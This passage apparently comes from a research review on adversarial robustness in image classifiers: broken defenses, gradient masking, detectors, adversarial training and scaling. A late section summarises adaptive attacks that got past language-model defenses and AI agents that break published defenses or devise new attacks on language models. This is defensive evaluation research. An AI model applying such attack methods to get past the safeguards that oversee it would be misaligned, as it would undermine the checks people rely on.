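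The resizing defense's developers had considered an attack that accounts for all the random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Thermometer encoding's developers made a stronger version of their defense by adding adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated as it learns. They reported 80% robust accuracy, which fell to 30% under a stronger attack. Adversarial training alone, as Mądry and colleagues had done it, kept 47% in the same study. The combination did worse because the encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

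Testing improved quickly after that. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defenses from the leading conferences, trying to cover a variety of ideas, and got past every one. Most of the defenses added no robustness. They offered to share their code or adversarial examples with the developers. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

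Breaking these thirteen defenses took no new techniques. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack that once beat some other defense, without working out how to attack their own. In several cases the attack maximized a quantity that did not correspond to a wrong label, so it could fail to produce one even if it maximized that quantity perfectly. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. One of the defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the outputs jump erratically when the input changes slightly.

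*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective. This total doesn't give a failure rate, because researchers may prefer to attack defenses they already suspect are weak. The nine defenses from 2018 are better evidence, because Athalye and colleagues took every paper of that kind from one conference. The two that survived were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a similar defense with a much weaker claim.

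### Detecting attacks instead of resisting them

Some defenses try to detect adversarial examples and reject them instead of labeling them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network to tell natural images from altered ones, and others used statistical tests or blurred the image and checked whether the label changed. Six of the ten worked much less well than their developers believed, even when the attacker didn't know there was a detector. Against an attacker who knew all about them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

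One detector added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a network for handwritten digits and trained it on altered images. It caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the retrained network directly and succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 size of the change they needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Because the detector is itself a neural network, an attacker can also use its gradient to search for an image that is mislabeled but passes as natural. On CIFAR-10 the detector failed even without such an attack, because catching 70% of adversarial examples meant also rejecting 40% of natural images.

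Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that these failures have a common cause. Suppose a detector is robust on an image x up to a distance ε. This means that it labels x correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never refuses to answer:

1. Give the input to the detector. If the detector returns a label, use that label.
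2. If the detector rejects the input, search all the points within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that point.

This classifier is robust up to ε/2. If the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, then x itself lies within the area searched, so the search can always find an acceptable point. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the detector never gives a wrong label that close to x. Error-correcting codes work by the same logic, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

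The classifier would take far too long to use because it has to search the whole area, but the theorem is still useful for checking claims about detectors. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. One detector was claimed to be robust on MNIST to changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest example of a different digit. With that budget, an attacker can often replace a 3 with a real picture of an 8.

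The theorem doesn't rule out a good detector, because it doesn't account for speed. If robust classifiers exist but take too much computation, as Bubeck and colleagues suspect, then a fast detector might be possible where a fast classifier isn't. Tramèr doubts this, and argues from the results of Schmidt and colleagues that current robust classifiers lack data, not computing power. Among methods with proven robustness, detectors reach similar accuracy to classifiers at about twice the budget, as the theorem predicts. The best such classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 brightness levels, and a detector had 37% at 8 levels.

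### What a sound test requires

Athalye and colleagues ask developers to begin with a claim that others can test, such as 90% accuracy at ε = 0.031 against an attacker with full access. They don't consider a limit on the attacker's computing time meaningful, because a defense that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Developers should then attack the finished defense with full knowledge of how it works, and attack it again if they change it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) turned advice of this kind into guidelines for the field.

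Developers should also combine their attacks image by image. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the test images and a second attack fools it on the other half. The model's robust accuracy is 50% against either attack alone, but an attacker who tries both will fool it on every image.

A common sign of masked gradients is that a weaker attack beats a stronger one. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and a full-access attack at least as well as a query-only one. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient attack has missed. A larger perturbation budget should lead to more successes, and with an unlimited budget accuracy should fall to zero, since the attacker can replace the whole image. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in voting, one network kept 16% accuracy against an attack that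 could change every pixel by the full 255 levels. The attack was at fault, and the result led the researchers to look for a better one. In the original results for thermometer encoding, the stronger version had 80% accuracy under direct attack but only 67% on examples transferred from another model, which should have been the weaker attack.

These five signs come from Athalye and colleagues, who warned that they might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat passing all five checks as proof that a defense was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defense that adds random noise can pass all five even when its apparent strength comes from masking.

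In 2020, Croce and Hein's AutoAttack standardized the attacks used to test defenses. It runs a fixed series of different attacks, including versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. Developers don't choose any settings, so they can't weaken the attacks by choosing badly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare defenses under the same limit on how much an attack can change the input. This makes published results comparable and exposes many weak defenses with little effort. But AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every defense, so it can't replace an attack designed for a particular one.

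### A defense from 2024

A defense described in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made the difference clear. It has three parts. The first makes copies of the image at four resolutions, from 32 pixels wide down to 4, and adds noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and color. The network receives all the copies at once, an idea the researchers took from the constant small movements of the human eye.

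The second part takes predictions from many layers inside the network as well as from the last. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes a network label a dog as a car, the network's middle layers still mostly predict "dog". The third part, CrossMax, combines these predictions. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then uses, for example, the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so an attacker gains little by completely fooling one layer.

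Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8 levels, they reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The CIFAR-100 result was about 5 points better than the best existing defense, and they had used no adversarial training. When they changed an image to make their network assign it to a particular class, the changes looked like that class to a person, whereas changes made against ordinary networks look like noise. They also took this as a sign that their network relied on the same features as people do.

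Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retested the defense in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They trained it with its public code because the larger models behind the highest figures were not available. They then attacked 100 test images. The rows from PGD down to the larger attack add one improvement at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
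|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy of the network without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the defense's randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Most of the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the loss around an image, they found many sharp spikes, caused mainly by the random changes to the input. CrossMax also made the gradient harder to use. Replacing it with a plain average gave the attacker a usable gradient, and the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the full defense.

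An existing test would have revealed the problem. It retrains the last layer of a network so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether an attack can find it. The attack from the original evaluation found it only 60% of the time. The human-looking changes were real, but they were poor evidence of robustness, since ME-Net, one of the thirteen defenses broken in 2020, had produced similar ones.

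An earlier version of the retest, from November 2024, had a serious error of its own. It reported that accuracy fell almost to zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) traces this result to a bug. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original image. The total change could therefore reach an easily visible 160 levels instead of 8. The attackers acknowledged the mistake, and the figures in the table come from their corrected version. They now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

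Fort also tested a stronger version of the defense with a correct budget and got a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, which is better than the 13.6% in the retest but still far below 48%. He adds that some of the successful attacks may not be model errors. At a lecture, he showed the audience an altered picture of a house that the model classified as a road, and one of the sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of options, most of the audience chose the same labels as the model. If this were common, a budget of 8 levels would be too large for such small images, because the correct label would sometimes change. Two pictures and a short list of options are not enough to show that it is common.

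### Language models, and attacks by AI

Defenses for language models also keep getting broken. Nasr and colleagues examined twelve of them in 2025 and found that adaptive attacks got past most, a result also noted in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Rando and colleagues argue that research on language models is in a worse position than research on images ever was. Progress on images was slow even for small perturbations, where researchers agree on how large a perturbation can be and can count the wrong labels. A language model has no single task to get right, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a failure and what an attacker may do. Without agreement on both, two groups that test the same defense may be unable to compare their results.

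Testing might improve if AI could do more of it. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy had worked on all thirteen defenses. But Tramèr's group and Zhang's group both found that attackers no longer need new ideas to break a defense and can instead apply known ones patiently and thoroughly. AI agents have become good at this kind of work.

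AutoAdvExBench measures how well AI agents can break defenses. Carlini and colleagues collected 51 implementations of published image defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent gets a defense's code and 1,000 images, and it succeeds if it cuts the defense's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the published defenses. In the July version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their agents together broke 37% of the published defenses and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model on the published defenses, Claude Opus 4, broke 30%.

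Many of the agents' failures to break defenses had little to do with robustness. In the March tests, the best agent got only 31 of the 51 defenses running in a usable form and obtained a gradient for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of a software library. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so these figures probably understate what current ones can do. Masking was a more fundamental obstacle. The agents never found a way around a defense whose gradient pointed in unhelpful directions.

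By March 2026, agents had moved on to improving the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents, mostly by recombining known ideas, devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It proposes that every new defense should face at least this kind of automated search. Cost is no obstacle, since the agents in the March 2025 tests spent between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Developers could run such a search before publishing a defense, but one that survives may only have masked its gradients well enough to defeat the agent.

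## How much does training on adversarial examples help, and what does it cost?

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to label the resulting images correctly, without relying on hiding anything from the attacker. On CIFAR-10, with attacks limited to changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, this has raised robust accuracy from about 1% to about 74%. But it makes training roughly ten times slower, somewhat reduces clean accuracy, and often fails to protect against kinds of attack not used in training.

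### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues look instead for the parameters with the lowest average worst-case loss:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the most damaging change to one image. The outer minimum is the defender's, and E stands for the average over images and their labels. If the worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no attack within the budget can change its label. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with PGD:

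1. Take a batch of training images, typically 128.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network as it currently is, from a random starting point in the ε-ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and their original, correct labels.
4. Move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Discard the altered images and return to step 1 with a new batch.

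The loop needs new adversarial examples after each update because the network has changed. Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although they also depend on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and PGD finds its true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily.

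On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and gave 45.8% robust accuracy. It worked much better on MNIST, with 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, even at a large perturbation budget of 0.3.

### Training time

An ordinary training step runs a batch forward and backward through the network once. Each PGD step does the same, so ten attack steps and one parameter update take 11 rounds instead of one. The attack only needs gradients for the pixels, so an efficient program can skip those for the parameters. This saves about a third of each attack round and brings the total down to nearly eight times the ordinary computation. Nine times is therefore a fair rough estimate, although Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put it at typically more than ten.

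Training on FGSM examples, which take a single step, would reduce the computation to about double that of ordinary training. This works for small budgets but can fail completely at larger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that FGSM training at a budget of 2 levels gave a CIFAR-10 network 74.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8 levels, the network had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that the network learns to handle only those. Starting the single step from a random point raised robust accuracy at 8 levels to 35.8%, and the best one-step method in the comparison reached 42.4%.

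### A dial between clean and robust accuracy

Zhang, Xing and colleagues' own method, TRADES, lets a developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from the fact that a network's errors under attack are of two kinds. The network gets some images wrong even without an attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the boundary with another class that an allowed change can push them across. The TRADES loss has a term for each:

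L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of L(f(x), f(x + δ)).

Here f(x) stands for the network's output probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second grows as the outputs for the altered and original images move apart, whatever the correct label is, so it pushes the boundary away from the training images. The number β sets the weight of the second term. For a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, Zhang and colleagues measured these results on CIFAR-10:

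| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β in TRADES brings diminishing returns. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, but going from 3 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 1.0. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.0% robust accuracy under the same attack. However, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues showing that TRADES can mask gradients for some choices of β, batch size and learning rate.

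### Robust overfitting

Much of the apparent lead of TRADES came from stopping training at the right time. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout training. It peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first planned cut in training step size, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Ordinary networks rarely lose test accuracy late in training like this, and developers usually train them for as long as is practical.

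Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on four image collections and under both norms. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4 levels, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5%. In their reproduction of TRADES on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 55.9% and ended at 49.4%, and plain adversarial training did just as well when stopped early. They used the test images to choose the stopping point, which slightly inflates both methods' results. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the gains reported for newer methods since 2017. Penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra unlabeled images sometimes improved on it, and the results varied widely from one point in training to the next.

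### Where results stand

The record has risen a good deal since then. As of April 2026, the top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 for a study of scaling laws, using 300 million additional synthetic images.

A second RobustBench entry adds an operation, MeanSparse, to the same network to remove small variations in its internal values. RobustBench lists its accuracy as 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under the most effective known attack, which eliminates the improvement over the original network. That attack computes its gradient through an approximation of the added operation, a standard way around gradient masking.

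*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. Papers on robustness rarely make this comparison, so a reader who sees 84% clean accuracy can't tell whether the defense lowered accuracy by two points or ten. The table shows the model with the highest AutoAttack score in each category. The last column gives the average loss of clean accuracy among models for which Bunzel found an ordinary network of exactly the same design.

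| Test | Clean accuracy, most robust model | Its robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, best ordinary model | Average loss, same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

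All four of the most robust models use MeanSparse, so the other robust accuracies may also be slightly too high. On CIFAR-10, the gap of 5.9 points means an error rate of 6.4% instead of 0.5%, or about 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Not all of this gap is due to robustness. The best ordinary models often have different designs, and some were trained on far more images, so the last column is a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

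Bunzel also gives averages that use a similar design when no exact match exists, but these are less reliable. The reported gap for the top CIFAR-100 model implies that its ordinary counterpart scores 95.34%, which is that counterpart's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100.

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Research has continued since, often on smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an add-on that raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by about 5 points on CIFAR-10. The add-on also modestly lowered clean accuracy, a common trade-off according to the paper.

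### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can come from the data, in which case no training method could remove it. They proved this for a simple task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each with a mean of 0.03 · y and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches y 99.9% of the time.

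An attacker who can shift every value by 0.06 can turn the average from 0.03 · y into −0.03 · y, which makes a classifier that relies on the weak features wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is still right 95% of the time, because a shift of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

No classifier for this task gets the best of both. If the strong feature is right with probability p, and a classifier's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

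δ · p / (1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with only 1% errors overall must get at least four-fifths of these right, and it can only do so by following the weak features against the strong one. When the strong feature is right, an attacker can reverse the weak ones, which makes the input look exactly like one from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier then follows the weak features at least four times out of five and gives the wrong label. That leaves at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. More data doesn't help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that uses the exact probabilities.

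Photographs may not resemble this task, in which the two classes overlap so much that an attacked member of one can be indistinguishable from a member of the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked for such overlap in four image collections. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. For the house-number pictures, the ratio was about three after they removed three faulty images out of 73,257.

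If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a perfect classifier exists for any budget below r. This classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of each class and picks the closest class. An altered image is less than r from its original, so it is more than r from every image of another class. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods. Like Schmidt and colleagues, they found a large gap between robust networks' results on training images and on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap.

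Their proof shows only that such a classifier exists. The classifier would need every image that each class could contain, and comparing a new photograph's pixels with those of a finite collection is a poor way to recognize it. Tsipras and colleagues had also anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from non-robust features, and will lose that part when they are trained not to use them.

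Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the tradeoff to a shortage of data. In their illustration, the true function is a staircase and the learner sees only a few points on it. A straight line through the points is a good approximation. Suppose the learner's curve must also be flat around each point, as the staircase is. The smoothest curve that meets this requirement swings too far elsewhere, so its average error is higher. The requirement is correct, but it increases the error because there are too few points to determine the rest of the curve. With enough points, the increase disappears.

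Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite on MNIST, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with very few images and reduced it with more. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and others in which, for small perturbations, the drop in clean accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

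They also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels 500,000 extra images, and a second network then undergoes adversarial training on these and the original images. This raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Early stopping could account for much of the robust gain, since Rice and colleagues used it to reach 56.8% with no extra images, but it less easily explains the clean gain. Clean accuracy was still below the 96.4% that an ordinary network reached when it learned from the same extra images.

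Training against some attacks doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. In the same study, rotating images by up to 30 degrees and shifting them by up to about 10% of their size reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.6% to 0.2%. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised accuracy under attack to 73.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly to 95.0%.

At the small perturbation budgets in common use, the loss of clean accuracy is better explained by a shortage of data and imperfect methods than by an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. The leading CIFAR-10 network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, has a clean accuracy only a few points below that of comparable ordinary networks. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and networks trained on it lose nearly twice as much accuracy. But no one has closed the gap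 on harder datasets, so adversarially trained networks deployed today are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

### Attacks that training did not include

Adversarial training requires choosing in advance how large a change to defend against and which norm to measure it with, but real attackers aren't bound by either choice. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. It held up against smaller changes, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

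Training for a larger budget helps only up to a point. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network was trained with ten-step PGD, apparently at the same budget used to test it. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0% at 8 levels, 33.3% at 12, 22.3% at 16 and 11.5% at 32, barely better than guessing.

Accuracy can fall even further when the attack uses a different norm from the one used in training. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels lets each pixel change by at most 8 levels, so training with it does not penalize sensitivity to large changes in a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested networks against attacks that can change a few pixels by any amount. A ResNet-18 trained for the ℓ∞ norm fell to about 5% accuracy when the attack could change 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10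 image.

Leaderboards that rank models under one norm at a time don't show this weakness. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and found that their worst result was 23.5 points below their average. Talluri also summarizes a larger 2023 comparison by Dai and colleagues, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. The models did worse than random guessing when scored on the most damaging attack. That is a severe standard, but a real attacker can also choose the attack that works best. Dai and colleagues have since trained networks on one attack type after another while preserving resistance to the earlier ones. According to Talluri, this still doesn't guarantee resistance to attack types left out of training.

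## Are networks with more parameters easier or harder to defend?

Having more parameters might make a network vulnerable, might be necessary to make it robust, or might mean that defending it takes too many resources. On current evidence, large networks are no more fragile than small ones, and robust networks do seem to need extra parameters. The resources needed to defend large networks vary enormously with the task and the attack.

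### Size does not create the weakness

Even a small model can have adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression had only 784 weights, one per pixel, and FGSM fooled it on nearly every digit. Its weakness came from the number of inputs, and a designer can add parameters to a network without adding inputs.

Among ordinary vision models, larger ones tend to resist attacks somewhat better. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks altered test images in ways that people can see, for example by laying a pattern of shapes over them or adding noise and blur. On average, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for a model with ten times as many parameters. Ten times as many training images lowered it by only 3.2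 points, and this may overstate the effect of the extra images, because the models trained on more images also tended to be larger.

The choice of training images mattered as well as their number. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and failed on 10.3% of the images it had otherwise classified correctly. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images were almost as robust. On one of the harder tests, six people scored above 93% at every level of difficulty, while most of the models on the same test got much worse as the difficulty increased. But none of these tests used small, optimized changes like those PGD produces.

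### A law of robustness

Whether a network must be large to resist adversarial examples is partly a mathematical question. The Lipschitz constant of a function, L, is the most its output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with the boundary at 0. If L is 1, an attacker has to move a cat image by at least 1 to reach the boundary. If L is 50, moving it by 0.02 may be enough.

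Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower limit on L. Take n training examples with d input values each, whose labels contain some noise, and a model with p parameters that fits those labels more closely than the noise should allow. Then, leaving out logarithmic terms and a factor for how close the fit is,

L ≥ √(n · d / p).

A model needs about n parameters to fit n labels, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns, but it needs about n × d to fit them smoothly, with L around 1. For CIFAR-10, n × d is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million parameters. A model with 50,000 parameters would have an L of at least 55, and one with 6 million would have an L of at least 5.

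The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses between +1 and −1:

1. Pick one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. It therefore can't often equal +1 and also often equal −1, and the rarer of the two values has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²).
2. To fit all n labels, the function has to hit that rare value on about half of the examples. The chance of this is at most about e^(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
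3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L².

Real labels are mostly predictable, but the argument applies to the unpredictable part, the noise, which a network can fit only by memorizing it. Without noise, a simple smooth function might fit everything, and the argument would not imply a minimum size. A developer can also avoid the minimum by stopping training before the network memorizes the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that Rice and colleagues did this when they stopped adversarial training early.

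Having enough parameters doesn't make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke describe a function that reaches their limit by storing every training image with its label, which takes n × (d + 1) numbers. It outputs the stored label close to each image and fades smoothly to zero farther away. The function is smooth but useless for new photographs, which almost always fall where the output is zero. The law covers only the fit to training examples, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) is an attempt to connect it to robustness on new ones. Training may also fail to find a smooth solution even when one exists. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models whose first layer stays random while only the last is trained. By the researchers' measure, these models stay fragile at any size.

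The 154 million figure is also uncertain. The first step of the proof assumes that the data is spread out in a particular way, as points on a sphere are. Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped that assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and got a weaker limit, under which about n parameters might be enough. The right d may also be much smaller than the number of pixel values. If d is 20, close to Salvatore and colleagues' estimate for a single CIFAR-10 class, the requirement falls to a million parameters.

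Bubeck and Sellke tried this kind of correction and called the results highly speculative. They estimated that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million parameters for MNIST. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from chance level to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke's estimate is therefore somewhat high, but one parameter per image would have given only 60,000. They estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet, while the networks trained to be robust on it at the time had at most about a billion.

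The theorem is better supported than these applications. Peter has extended it to sequences of dependent data and to models with several outputs. He also reports that in July 2026 Shmalo proved, up to a logarithmic factor, the two-layer network conjecture that led to the law.

### What larger networks and more data achieve

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows in practice. They used adversarial training on eight sizes of one CIFAR-10 design, from 6 to 316 million parameters, with 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the loss under attack, the simplest of which is

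loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain if N and D were both infinite. Better synthetic images lower both E and B.

According to the fit, a developer with good synthetic images should increase the number of parameters (N) and the number of training images (D) at about the same rate. By that rule, the record network of the time, with 267 million parameters, was trained on too few images. Using the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters on more images and got a robust accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 70.7% for the old record. A larger network can therefore be less robust than a smaller one trained with the same amount of computation.

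Their largest run used 300 million synthetic images and took more than 10^21 operations. It produced the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, with a robust accuracy of 73.7%. By the usual rule of thumb, training Llama 7B, a language model with nearly 7 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10^22 operations. Training a network to sort thumbnail photographs into ten classes under attack therefore took at least a fortieth as much computation as training Llama 7B.

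The formula predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly with further scaling and level off near 90%, even with an unlimited supply of perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people, who also score about 90% on these images, would take around 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the compute used in their record run. An extrapolation that large is only a rough guide, and a better training method would change it. Still, it makes scaling alone an implausible way to match people on this benchmark.

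Scaling has helped more on ImageNet, where networks had more room to improve. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network by Wang and others with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples. The network reached 71% robust accuracy at a budget of 4 levels, more than 10 points above earlier work.

### Images that no longer fit their labels

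To find out why robust accuracy would stop at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4 labeled the altered images, and the three people then labeled the originals. The people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the altered versions. Assuming they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set was 90.5%.

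People no longer give the official label for about a tenth of the attacked images. Some of these images show nothing recognizable. Others clearly show the wrong thing, such as a horse that the attack has turned into a passable picture of another animal. In a stricter count, Bartoldson and colleagues called an image invalid unless two of the four judges, or one confident person, had labeled it correctly. By that count, 727 images, or 7% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

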